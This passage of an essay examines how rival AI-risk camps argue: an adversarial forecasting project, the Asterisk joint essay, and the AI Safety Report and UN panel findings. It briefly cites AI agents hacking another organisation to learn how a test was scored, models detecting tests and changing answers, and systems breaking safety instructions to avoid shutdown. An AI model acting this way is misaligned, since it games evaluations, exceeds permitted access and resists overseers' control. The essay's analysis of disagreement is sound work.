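Open Philanthropy funded the collaboration, its staff recommended or approved the concerned experts, and its researchers were to judge whether AI had caused a catastrophe. Many of the concerned participants came from the Effective Altruism community. People outside that community, or who worry about AI for other reasons, might have had different cruxes. The sceptical group included only two domain experts, so the results are weak evidence about sceptical AI researchers such as LeCun.

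The exchange was also lopsided. The organisers gave the sceptics a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, and most of the sceptics attended three sessions with outside experts. The concerned group had no comparable introduction to the case for scepticism. The project was therefore a better test of whether sceptics could be persuaded than of whether concerned participants could be reassured.

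The way participants were selected may have both reduced and added to the lack of convergence. The organisers chose people who communicated well and cooperated, which should have made persuasion easier. But they drew the sceptics from people whose forecasts in the earlier tournament were below 1%, which may have left out those most open to the other side's arguments.

Each group had eleven people, so chance also affected which questions ranked highest. Rosenberg and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing new groups of eleven from the same participants, with repeats allowed. The concerned group's question about alignment researchers stayed near the top, but much of the ranking was mostly noise, especially for the sceptics.

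The wording of the questions also caused problems. One asked about two disasters caused by AI within three years, the second larger than the first. When the concerned participants spent about ten minutes on it, they gave a median 37% chance of existential catastrophe if the answer turned out to be yes. When they spent about an hour on a more detailed version, the median was 17%, so a yes that had raised their estimate of the risk now lowered it. Their individual answers to the detailed version ranged from 6% to 90%, perhaps because they were imagining very different disasters or very different responses to them.

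Participants also did not reliably predict how their own estimates would change. The concerned participants had often said that particular policies would not change their estimates much, yet several lowered them during the project because governments had begun to pay attention. The researchers suggest trying smaller groups, in-person meetings and more research support. Mellers and colleagues have since used AI to assist an adversarial collaboration on another subject.

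### Evidence before 2030

Most of the project's questions are about what will have happened by 2030, and evidence that arrives before then may be hard to classify. An example would be AI agents breaking into another organisation's computers during a test of their hacking skills to find out how the test was scored.

Such an incident would not settle the METR crux. The answer is yes only if testers conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation, and a break-in during an evaluation wouldn't establish all three. The incident would be more relevant to another of the project's questions, whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it showed power-seeking behaviour. Hacking on the system's own initiative counts as such behaviour, but the answer also depends on how the developer responds. The median sceptic gave this question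 a 5% chance of a yes, and would have gone only from 0.1% to 0.2% if that happened.

The two sides could also interpret the same incident differently. A sceptic might point out that the agents were seeking information about a test, not power over people. A concerned participant might reply that this is the danger they had described, because the agents broke into another organisation's computers in pursuit of an unrelated goal.

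Fast progress in AI may also affect the dispute less than one might expect. The gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad surprised both groups from the earlier tournament. The collaboration's participants considered a harder achievement, whether AI would be responsible for solving one of several famous problems in mathematics by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, but neither group expected such a success to change its estimate of existential catastrophe much.

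The institute appears to have published no new forecasts from the 22 participants since the project ended. Asking them again would take little effort and need not wait until 2030. In 2023 they recorded what they would believe after certain events, so a short survey after any of those events could show whether their beliefs changed as they predicted.

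## Documents and dialogues written by opponents together

Opponents can also argue in writing, or try to draft a text they will all sign. They choose their own questions and can explain their reasons at length, which forecasting surveys rarely allow. Nobody has run such exchanges as experiments, so they are best read as case reports about a few people.

### Two early dialogues

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about AI in a long series of posts on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI system might rewrite its own design and outgrow the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson also expected machines to transform the economy, but he thought that many teams would trade and copy each other's advances, so no single project would get far ahead. Their posts showed that they mainly disagreed about how concentrated the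 new power would be. Neither changed his mind, and later evidence did not bring them closer. When the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play Go better than any human in 2017, Yudkowsky took this as support for his view, and Hanson replied that one board game revealed little about general intelligence.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published another set of conversations from late 2021, mostly typed in an online chat. Paul Christiano, a fellow alignment researcher, expected AI to have large and growing economic effects for years before it became overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky expected much less warning. They had trouble finding anything to bet on because they predicted similar events for the next few years, but they found one question, which was whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad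 by 2025. Christiano gave this a chance of less than 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Someone who had trusted the two men's views equally should now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one, a shift from 50% to 67%. This modest gain concerns the speed of progress in mathematics more than how much warning people will get. Neither man gave up his main position during the conversations.

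### A failed search for disagreement

Two publications from April 2025 became the best-known statements of opposite views about AI's future. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and their co-authors, describes AI companies automating their own research and soon building superintelligence. Two weeks later, by coincidence, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to be gradual because companies, professions and regulators take a long time to adapt.

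The two sides debated each other several times that year, once at the public event that *Existential and/or Normal Technology* summarises. In July, Larsen, Kapoor and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop hosted by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. They looked for near-term questions they strongly disagreed on and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a list of agreements from his conversations with both sides, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied it represented their views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues published it in the magazine Asterisk on 12 November 2025.

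This procedure let everyone veto how the text described them, which people placed on most maps of opinion can't do. But because each side could correct the sentences about itself, the finished text doesn't show how well either could have described the other without help, which a full paraphrase test would.

The failed search is also informative. If the two camps do expect the same things to happen over the next few years, questions about those years will make poor cruxes, because the answers will do little to settle which camp is right about later decades.

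### What they agreed on

Several of the essay's eleven points depend on "strong AGI", which the authors define as AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and cheaper. The table shows six of the points and what each side added. The rows on the flight to Paris and on the arrival of strong AGI are two parts of the same point.

| Agreed statement | Narayanan and Kapoor | The *AI 2027* authors |
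|---|---|---|
| By 2027 or 2028, AI may beat human experts on every benchmark in the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 technical reports | High scores do not mean that AI can easily take over the underlying job | Some of these benchmarks are important evidence about automating AI research |
| At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably on an ordinary website | Such flaws will probably last much longer than ten years | Such flaws will probably disappear within ten years |
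| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | It is not coming any time soon | Their median dates are 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | It will follow the path of earlier general-purpose technologies | Something far more important will follow very quickly |
| Alignment is unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Other methods of control will help to manage the effects | Those methods will fail as AI becomes superhuman |
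| Current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems | People will still have the job of controlling AI | This might change once developers can rigorously show that a system is safe |
| Rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous | Outside bottlenecks could prevent an explosion of progress | They expect such an explosion |

The other points are that AI will be "normal" until strong AGI arrives, that it would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within a decade, that governments need more technical expertise, that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, and that developers should face independent audits and disclosure rules.

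The flight to Paris is a clear case of agreement, because both sides pictured the same event and neither would be very surprised by it. Before reading the essay, a follower of Narayanan and Kapoor might have assumed that *AI 2027* predicted near-perfect digital assistants by then.

Other points are broad enough for people with very different expectations to accept. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI is 2030, so he would say it will "probably not" arrive before 2029, even if he puts the chance at 40%. Someone who puts it at 1% would say the same. Similarly, a person who expects AI to be about as big as the internet and one who expects superintelligence can both agree that it will be "at least as big as the internet".

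The agreement that strong AGI within a decade would be abnormal is conditional. Suppose Maya gives strong AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 and Tom gives it 5%. Both think that if it does arrive, there is a 90% chance that it will transform daily life, and that nothing else will do so by then. Their forecasts of such a transformation are:

Maya: 0.6 × 90% = 54%

Tom: 0.05 × 90% = 4.5%

They agree about what strong AGI would do, but still differ by almost 50 points on what will happen. The agreement is useful because it lets them focus on whether strong AGI is coming. It also gives critics a definite test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since the two accept that it will have failed, or at least stopped being useful, if strong AGI is in use within the decade.

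Some headings are stronger than the text beneath them. One rules out letting AIs make important decisions or control critical systems, but the paragraph below it covers only current AI. The authors also expect that AI in early 2029 will be unable to discover new science "independently", but they don't define the word, so people could disagree about whether a discovery counts if humans chose the problem and checked the answer.

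The two sides' views had converged somewhat before the essay appeared. Since April, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030, Larsen's from 2031 to 2033 and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. The three attribute this to events and to improvements in their forecasting model, and do not mention being persuaded by the other side.

### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor defined the disputed word "normal" at the start of their original essay. They used it to reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species. They did not mean to understate AI's effects, since electricity and the internet were normal in the same sense.

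Scott Alexander, one of the authors of *AI 2027*, replied that summer in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He argued that AI is abnormal because it is so general, and so like a human assistant, that people can fit it into almost any job without waiting for their institutions. In September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, tried to clear up the confusion. The exchange contains at least four possible meanings of "AI is normal":

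- AI is unimportant. Nobody involved believes this.
- AI's effects on society are predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor deny it, and note that the rise of AI companions surprised most observers.
- AI will spread through the economy at roughly the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies. They believe this and Alexander does not.
- Governments should treat AI as they treat other powerful technologies. This is their recommendation, and their opponents accept only part of it.

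Only the last two are real disagreements. If Maya says that AI is abnormal because millions of people adopted it within months, and Tom answers that electricity was normal and changed everything, they have not contradicted each other. They would do better to drop the word "normal" and ask, for instance, what share of their working hours people will spend using AI in 2030.

Even some people who agreed with "AI as Normal Technology" misread it. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in the essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users, some of whom concluded that AI was normal after all. But the essay had argued that AI's effects would come slowly even if its abilities improved quickly, so one weak product didn't support its claim.

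They caused some of the confusion themselves. They describe their central thesis as a very weak claim, almost a tautology, that many people already accept. Yet in the same guide they write that controlling AI without aligning it does not seem particularly hard, and that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Both are strong claims that someone could reject while accepting the weak thesis.

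They also explain that they left the "a" out of their title, "AI as normal technology", because they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. Two months later they signed an essay whose first heading is "Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology". The heading implies the distinction they had rejected, though the text under it explains that "normal" here means AI works mostly as a tool, industries adopt it gradually, and people whose tasks it takes over can usually switch to other tasks.

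### Why the critique missed its target

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that Alexander mostly talked past them. They attribute this to the two sides having different worldviews, each a set of mutually supporting assumptions, vocabulary, methods and ways of reading evidence. A statement from one worldview can look foolish to someone who interprets it using the other.

Narayanan and Kapoor's opponents kept asking them what the world would look like in 2035 or 2045, and regarded the lack of an answer as a flaw. The two think detailed scenarios that far ahead are not worth writing, because so much depends on what people and institutions choose to do. The AI Futures Project responded by estimating Narayanan and Kapoor's timeline from their analogy with the Industrial Revolution. It came up with 50 to 100 years, which it labelled a guess.

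A second misunderstanding concerned forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander objected that there was no reason to think evolution on the savanna had pushed human forecasting to its limit. They replied that they had rejected this biological view of human ability in their essay, because people become more capable as their tools improve. But Alexander had also described how new tools and methods made forecasters better, so both sides were arguing against each other from the same belief that human performance can rise.

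A contest could answer the remaining question of whether the best AI can beat a trained team with good tools. The Forecasting Research Institute has since written that the best models are approaching superforecasters' accuracy, but a team with its own AI tools would be harder to beat.

The two sides also talked past each other about how much people use AI today. The AI Futures Project cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey in which about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Such figures can differ widely depending on what each survey counts as use. Figures for the general population also depend on the measure. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it was used for at most 3.5% of working hours. Alexander thinks hours are a poor measure of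 importance, because an official could take a national tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session. Narayanan and Kapoor think hours are a much better guide than the number of people who have tried the technology.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, was the most important point. Alexander called it the key disagreement and was surprised that the original essay hardly discussed it. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it was not a crux for them, since the main obstacles lie outside AI systems and better designs would not remove them. But they concede in a footnote to their guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. If seeing it achieved would lower their confidence in the thesis, it is at least a partial crux.

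The guide also explains why it is hard to find a middle position. The two camps have different accounts of how technology changes society, and combining half of each may produce something inconsistent. The two writers were already working on a joint statement, which sets out common ground rather than a middle position. It lists what both accounts already imply and does not, for example, suggest that superintelligence will arrive in 2050 as a compromise between 2030 and never.

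### Do they describe each other better now?

Later writing offers mixed evidence of mutual understanding. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander keeps some probability on very late dates for advanced AI, partly because intelligent people such as the "normal technology" team think such dates are possible. This shows respect and may have changed his forecast slightly, but he defers to their judgement without restating their reasons.

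In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a new research organisation and place views about AI on a chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the obstacles between AI's abilities and its effects. Kapoor and his colleagues place themselves high on both. They use the term "technological determinists" for people who take only the potential seriously and believe that superintelligence will overcome the obstacles. They place many heads of AI companies in this group, along with some of the industry's strongest critics.

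Kapoor and colleagues' description of determinists only partly fits the *AI 2027* team, whom they do not name. The AI Futures Project did write that AI companies could use superintelligence to overcome other bottlenecks, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. But Kapoor and colleagues also say that determinists often ignore organisational and regulatory obstacles, and Alexander's critique began with a long discussion of these. He accepted that industrial uses face more of them, but argued that AI companies, governments and armed forces matter most and would adopt AI quickly. The *AI 2027* team also agreed in Asterisk that AI would spread gradually before strong AGI. They would probably not accept "determinist" as a fair summary of their view.

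The same announcement comes closer to the other side's concerns on recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor had barely discussed this question in 2025, but it now comes first on their research agenda. They plan to test it through a project called CRUX, which gives AI agents long, open-ended tasks. In the project's first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that the agents had written.

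The signatories of the joint essay had promised to keep working together on measures that would show which future is approaching. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, introduced CRUX, which may serve that purpose, but none of the *AI 2027* authors co-wrote the paper. If the two sides don't agree on a test in advance, the losing side can more easily dismiss the result.

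It is also unclear how much the joint essay improved relations. The AI Futures Project had already called its opponents "75% allies", and Narayanan and Kapoor had taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations over the previous year. The two found these conversations more helpful than written rebuttals, because each side could ask basic questions in private before anything was published. Everyone who signed was willing to cooperate, and Alexander, whose critique had caused the clearest misunderstandings, was not among the three who spoke for *AI 2027*. There is also no comparison group of similar opponents who never wrote anything together.

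No one measured what readers learned, either. One reader, commenting under the essay, identified the core dispute as whether the main bottleneck lies inside AI systems or in the outside world, and asked what evidence would change each side's mind. That is a good summary, but a reader who writes one is probably not typical.

### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing why

The policy points in the joint essay are what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called incompletely theorised agreements, in which people support a measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. Maya and Tom might both want a law that makes AI companies report serious accidents, Maya because she thinks small accidents could give early warning of a loss of control, and Tom because he wants hospitals and banks to learn from each other's mistakes. They can support the same law without resolving their dispute about superintelligence.

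*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes using such agreements to unite researchers who worry about present harms, like biased algorithms, with those who worry about more advanced AI. It recommends them when the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. One example is caution about publishing AI research that others could misuse. Some people support this because they fear crime and misinformation, and others because they fear what will happen if developers share very powerful systems openly.

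They argue that policymakers may treat a divided field as a collection of interest groups. As a warning, they cite a published debate about nanotechnology between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003, which left people with a lasting caricature of the field. As successes, they cite the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering and the scientists whose united opposition to missile defences helped to bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. These examples make it plausible that unity helps, but three chosen cases cannot show how often it does. The Drexler–Smalley debate still shows that a written exchange between opponents can leave the public with a worse understanding of a subject.

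Stix and Maas also describe three weaknesses of such agreements. They may collapse when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out where they stop applying. They may end a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. And they may amount to a vague principle, such as "responsible AI", which hides the disagreement without leading to any action.

The joint essay does fairly well on the last of these. Its agreement on independent audits during and after training is specific enough to put into law, though "diffusion is generally good" is not. But the agreement on audits may not last if one finds, for example, that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Maya would block the model's release, while Tom would release it and spend more on detecting outbreaks and stockpiling vaccines.

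The real authors differ in a similar way. The AI Futures Project supports regulation of what companies can do and treaties in which countries agree to slow down. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026 that governments should rely mainly on making society more resilient. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI's unpredictable dangers justified "extraordinary" measures. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, had accurately summarised what they meant by "normal", so the exchange could move on to policy.

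Since Thompson had not defined "extraordinary", they proposed three signs that a measure is extraordinary: it responds to harms that have not yet happened, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, and it bypasses the usual democratic process. The more of these signs a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. A ban on releasing the model in the example would have at least the first two. Both camps could use this list to work out which responses to a failed audit they would accept, preferably before an audit fails.

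### RAND's shared goal

Predd and colleagues looked for agreement on a broader aim in their March 2026 paper for RAND. They argue that for humanity to benefit from AI, people must be able to live alongside it while keeping meaningful control over their future, and rival powers must remain stable enough for anyone to build such an arrangement. In their view, each condition depends on the other.

A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published a Chinese version of the paper and summarises the paper's diagnosis as a struggle to preserve humanity's ability to direct its own course. According to this summary, Predd and colleagues think that even the United States and China share an interest in avoiding futures in which they lose their self-determination.

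This is probably true, but it does not determine what either government should do. An official who wants to develop AI faster can say that losing the race would leave the country at its rival's mercy, while one who wants to slow down can say that the race is how people will lose control. Stix and Maas's objection to vague principles therefore applies to the shared goal, unless the two sides can also name policies it rules out.

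Opponents who write together would also need to agree on definitions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises in which participants advised a simulated National Security Advisor during an AI crisis. The participants' advice depended partly on what they understood AGI to be.

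## Official scientific assessments and living documents

An official assessment of AI may have a hundred contributors and the backing of thirty governments. That is too many to keep rewriting the text until nobody objects, as three or four opponents can with a joint essay, so the organisers need a rule for handling disagreements that remain at the end. They also have to keep the text current, because the field can change between the final draft and publication.

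### Who has the last word

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments backed the idea of a shared scientific report on advanced AI. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern machine learning, to chair it. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 96 contributors. The second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February and had more than a hundred.

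Governments nominate most members of the Expert Advisory Panel, and the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominate one member each. Thirty countries had nominees in 2025, including the United States, which chose an official from its Department of Commerce. The 2026 list has 29 countries and does not include the United States.

The panel advises, but it does not control the text. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedure for the first report:

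1. The Chair picks the writers and has the final say on the content, including the wording.
2. When panel members disagree, the Chair and the secretariat try to bring them to a consensus.
3. If that fails, the Chair decides.
4. Panel members see a near-final draft, and anyone who still disagrees can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The procedure gives this right to dissent only to the nominees, although the writers and senior advisers include people with well-known and opposing views. Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group for both editions, Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, informally reviewed the second. Readers cannot find out what any of them objected to.

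Neither edition lists an appendix of dissenting views in its contents, so a panel member's objection could appear only in a footnote. Both carry a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, including the Chair. In 2025 the contributors wrote that they continued to disagree on several questions, "minor and major". The 2026 edition has a milder statement that they "differ on some points".

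### "Some" and "others"

The 2024 procedure also requires the writers to state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. Bengio reported in 2025 that experts variously thought slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress possible, mainly because they disagreed about whether scaling (giving AI systems more data and computing power) would fix remaining weaknesses, such as unreliability on long tasks. This account of the disagreement is helpful because it identifies a result both sides can watch for. The second edition added forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress.

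The treatment of jobs in the 2026 edition is less clear. Bengio and colleagues contrast economists who predict modest effects with others who argue that wages and employment would fall significantly if AI surpassed people at nearly all tasks. An economist could hold both positions if she doubts that AI will get that far but accepts that wages would fall if it did. Bengio and colleagues get closer to the real disagreement when they trace it partly to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly everything more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear.

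These passages identify each side by numbered references to its publications. Readers can look up the references, but they will not learn how many experts hold each view. The summaries of LEAP's rationales have the same problem when they use "many" and "several".

### Keeping up

Bengio's team finished writing the first edition on 5 December 2024. Before it was published in January, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had done far better than earlier models on several hard tests. Bengio added a signed note at the front rather than reopen a text that 96 people had worked on, and footnotes in the summary of key findings refer to the note. Because the note was his own, he could say in it that he and many other experts had recently thought one of these results was out of reach.

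In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that October, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl announced the first "Key Update", a shorter document published between editions. According to AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the update warned that some models could tell when they were being tested and change their answers. A second update covered advances in managing risks.

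Even a yearly report with updates goes out of date quickly. The February 2026 edition states that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own had doubled every seven months, on average, since 2019. In July a UN panel gave a range of four to seven months for certain software tasks, and in November METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. These figures do not contradict each other, because they cover different periods. Over fourteen months, however, a seven-month doubling time gives a fourfold increase and a 3.6-month one gives roughly a fifteenfold increase, so an official who planned with the oldest figure could be badly wrong.

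Each section of the 2026 edition also has a part headed "Updates", which lists new evidence since the previous edition. This saves readers from comparing two long documents, but it doesn't show whether the experts have changed their minds.

### The UN's forty experts

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and its co-chairs are Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The Assembly excluded military uses of AI from the panel's work.

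The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that governments adopted a vague resolution because they could not agree on detailed operating principles for the panel. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had proposed more specific rules. A committee of experts would draft the annual report, and a separate advisory council could add footnotes of dissent. The council could also change the wording by a two-thirds majority, which is meant to encourage political support.

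The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreements. The panel first met in March 2026 and published its findings on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Its 40 members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings (presumably a slip for "unanimous"), and no member has to endorse every point. "Broad" agreement could therefore mean that one member objected to a finding or that a dozen did.

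### Two disagreements and seven gaps

In its preliminary report, the panel clearly describes only two disagreements between experts, one about how much AI will add to economic growth and the other about whether AI interfered with certain elections. A looser count could include a social media platform's objection to a test of what it showed voters, or the conflicting results of employment studies in the United States and Denmark. The panel also mentions that some forecasters expect AI-written code to speed up progress, without giving the views of those who don't.

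It never names the experts on both sides of a disagreement. On growth, a footnote identifies Goldman Sachs as the source of one estimate, and numbered references lead to other sources. On elections, it refers only to "some experts" and "others".

Missing evidence gets more attention. The panel lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up across an economy
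- effects on the labour market
- the use of AI by non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons
- environmental costs
- the global supply chain
- how well existing rules for AI work
- long-term effects on individuals and societies

Missing evidence and disagreement call for different responses. A government can pay for measurements if nobody has measured the water used by data centres, but when two groups of economists have seen the same data and still reach different conclusions, the government needs to know which assumption they disagree about.

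The panel comes closest to explaining why experts disagree when it discusses growth. The lowest estimates put AI's contribution to productivity at under 1% over ten years. A middle group expects total output to be 5% to 7% higher after ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. In a footnote, the panel cites a large survey of economists and other forecasters, which found that most of their disagreement remains even when they all assume the same pace of AI progress. The panel infers that the debate is about how labour markets absorb AI. This goes a little beyond the finding, which makes it unlikely that different expectations about AI progress explain most of the disagreement, but doesn't establish what does.

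The figures are also hard to compare. The survey's median is 1.2%, which looks close to "under 1%". But 1.2% is a yearly rate, and over ten years it would compound to about 13%:

1.012¹⁰ = 1.127

The main text describes the 1.2% as AI's contribution to productivity, but the footnote describes it as overall productivity growth, some of which would happen without AI. A reader could easily think that two estimates of different things nearly agree.

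An early section of the report states that deepfakes have heavily influenced some elections. The report mentions only in a box fifteen pages later that experts dispute whether recent cases amount to AI-enabled interference. An official who stopped reading before the box would take a disputed claim as settled. The panel had about three months to write the report, which may explain this inconsistency and some smaller ones. For example, the summary compares jobs in 2018 with those in 1945, while the main text compares them with those in 1940.

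The panel intends to revise its findings over time. It plans short thematic briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI rules, and the United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. The briefs could suit contested questions well, since a few pages on one dispute would leave room to explain who holds which view.

### Loss of control in three texts

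"Loss of control" means AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The two bodies treat it differently.

| | AI Safety Report, 2025 | AI Safety Report, 2026 | UN preliminary report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's systems | Broad consensus that they cannot cause it | They lack the necessary abilities | Some have broken safety instructions in laboratories to avoid shutdown |
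| Likelihood | Some experts think it implausible, some likely, and some a modest risk that deserves attention | Some think it implausible, others likely enough to deserve attention | The risk grows significantly as systems gain more freedom to act |
| Why experts disagree | Evidence is hard to interpret and extrapolate | They expect different abilities, behaviour and uses of future AI | No disagreement mentioned |

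The first edition of the AI Safety Report described experts who thought loss of control likely as a separate group, while the second groups them with people who consider it a modest risk. The first edition also referred to "the next several years", and the second gives no period. Neither change appears under "Updates", so readers cannot tell whether opinion shifted or the writers just shortened the passage.

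The second edition explains the sceptics' reasons better. Bengio and colleagues write that some sceptics think AI will never develop the necessary abilities, while others trust monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. A test showing that AI can evade its monitors would trouble the second group more than the first.

It is surprising that the UN panel doesn't mention the disagreement. Bengio led both projects, and at least three other people worked on both the 2026 edition and the UN report, so the panel must have known about the dispute. Limited space partly explains the omission, since the AI Safety Report has eight pages on the subject and the UN report has one paragraph and a few shorter mentions. The panel may also have settled on "grows significantly" because people with very different estimates can accept that wording, as they can the broader points in the Asterisk essay.

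*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the 2025 edition's three views on how likely loss of control is. Once someone has written a disagreement down, researchers can pass it on as easily as a finding.

### What the climate panel left out

The UN's environment and weather agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Scientists write its long reports, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Governments cannot easily disown sentences they have accepted, so the summary has unusual authority. Line-by-line approval also creates pressure to settle on wording that no government will block.

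The West Antarctic ice sheet is the best-known example of this drawback. In 2001 the IPCC reported wide agreement that a major loss of this ice was very unlikely before 2100. By the next assessment, in 2007, new observations had weakened that agreement, and the authors could not settle on a projection. They published a range for sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s that excluded any future rapid changes in the flow of ice, the part of the problem that experts disagreed about most, though they warned in the summary that higher values were possible.

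Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer studied this episode through interviews and IPCC documents in *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* (2012). They concluded that new evidence made it harder for the IPCC's authors to produce a projection, but so did the way the IPCC had chosen them and divided them into writing groups. So a gap in an official report may reflect how a committee worked as well as what scientists knew.

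In 2021 the IPCC found a better way to present the same uncertainty. It gave a likely range for sea-level rise and added a statement, marked as low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. A city planning a flood barrier could then decide whether to prepare for the larger rise.

IPCC authors also grade the evidence for a finding (limited, medium or robust) separately from the agreement about it (low, medium or high). Findings about loss of control would probably rate as limited evidence and low agreement, whereas findings about data centres' water use might rate as limited evidence but high agreement. The UN's AI panel could adopt these grades without changing anything else, and readers could then tell where the panel disagrees and where it lacks evidence.

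### One agreed text or named minorities

Suppose ten experts estimate the chance of some AI disaster. Eight say 1% and two say 30%, so the median is 1% and the average is 6.8%. A committee summarizing these estimates in one sentence might write that most experts consider the disaster unlikely. This is true, but a minister who reads it doesn't learn that two of the ten put the chance at 30%, or why they disagree with the other eight.

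| Way of recording dissent | Where it appears | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | UN panel, AI Safety Report | Someone may disagree with something |
| "Some experts" and "others" | AI Safety Report, occasionally the UN panel | The positions, but not how many people hold them |
| Footnote or appendix | An option for the AI Safety Report's advisory panel | A particular objection |
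| Grades of evidence and agreement | IPCC | How far experts agree on a finding |
| Published review comments | IPCC | Individual objections and the authors' replies |

The case for one agreed text is mainly practical. Governments that distrust each other can negotiate from the same document, and none can pick the scientist it prefers. Stix and Maas's worry that officials will treat a divided field as a set of interest groups also applies. Some nominees to the AI Safety Report's panel work for ministries, and signed dissents could turn a scientific review into a record of national positions. Signed dissents would also give a lone objector as much attention as dozens of colleagues who agreed.

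Named dissent lets the minority state its own case, which removes the risk that the majority will misdescribe it. It also lets readers check later who was right. The UN panel's press release quotes the two co-chairs by name, and Ressa's warning that humanity will fail to realise AI's gains on its present course is starker than most of the report. The other 38 members have no similar place to say where they differ.

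A reasonable compromise would keep one main text and allow short dissents on the most important findings. Dissenters could state how many members share their view, why they hold it, and what evidence would change their minds. Giving the number would stop readers from giving a lone view too much weight, and naming the evidence would turn the objection into a possible crux. The AI Safety Report's procedure already allows dissents, so the main change would be to ask for them.

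No one has shown which approach leaves officials better informed about AI. The AI Safety Report's review process collects comments from experts, companies and civil society groups, but does not test what policymakers understand from a draft. The UN report likewise gives no measurements of its readers' understanding. The UN's meeting on AI governance in Geneva, days after the report came out, would have been a good opportunity to test this. Organisers could have asked delegates, before and after they read the report, to explain why experts disagree about loss of control.

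### Guides that anyone can correct

Online guides can change much faster than official reports, since an editor can replace a paragraph in an afternoon. AISafety.info is a collection of questions and answers about the dangers of advanced AI, started by Rob Miles, who makes educational videos on the subject. Volunteers and paid editors draft its answers in shared online documents. Readers can comment on a draft or suggest changes, and editors review each answer before publishing it.

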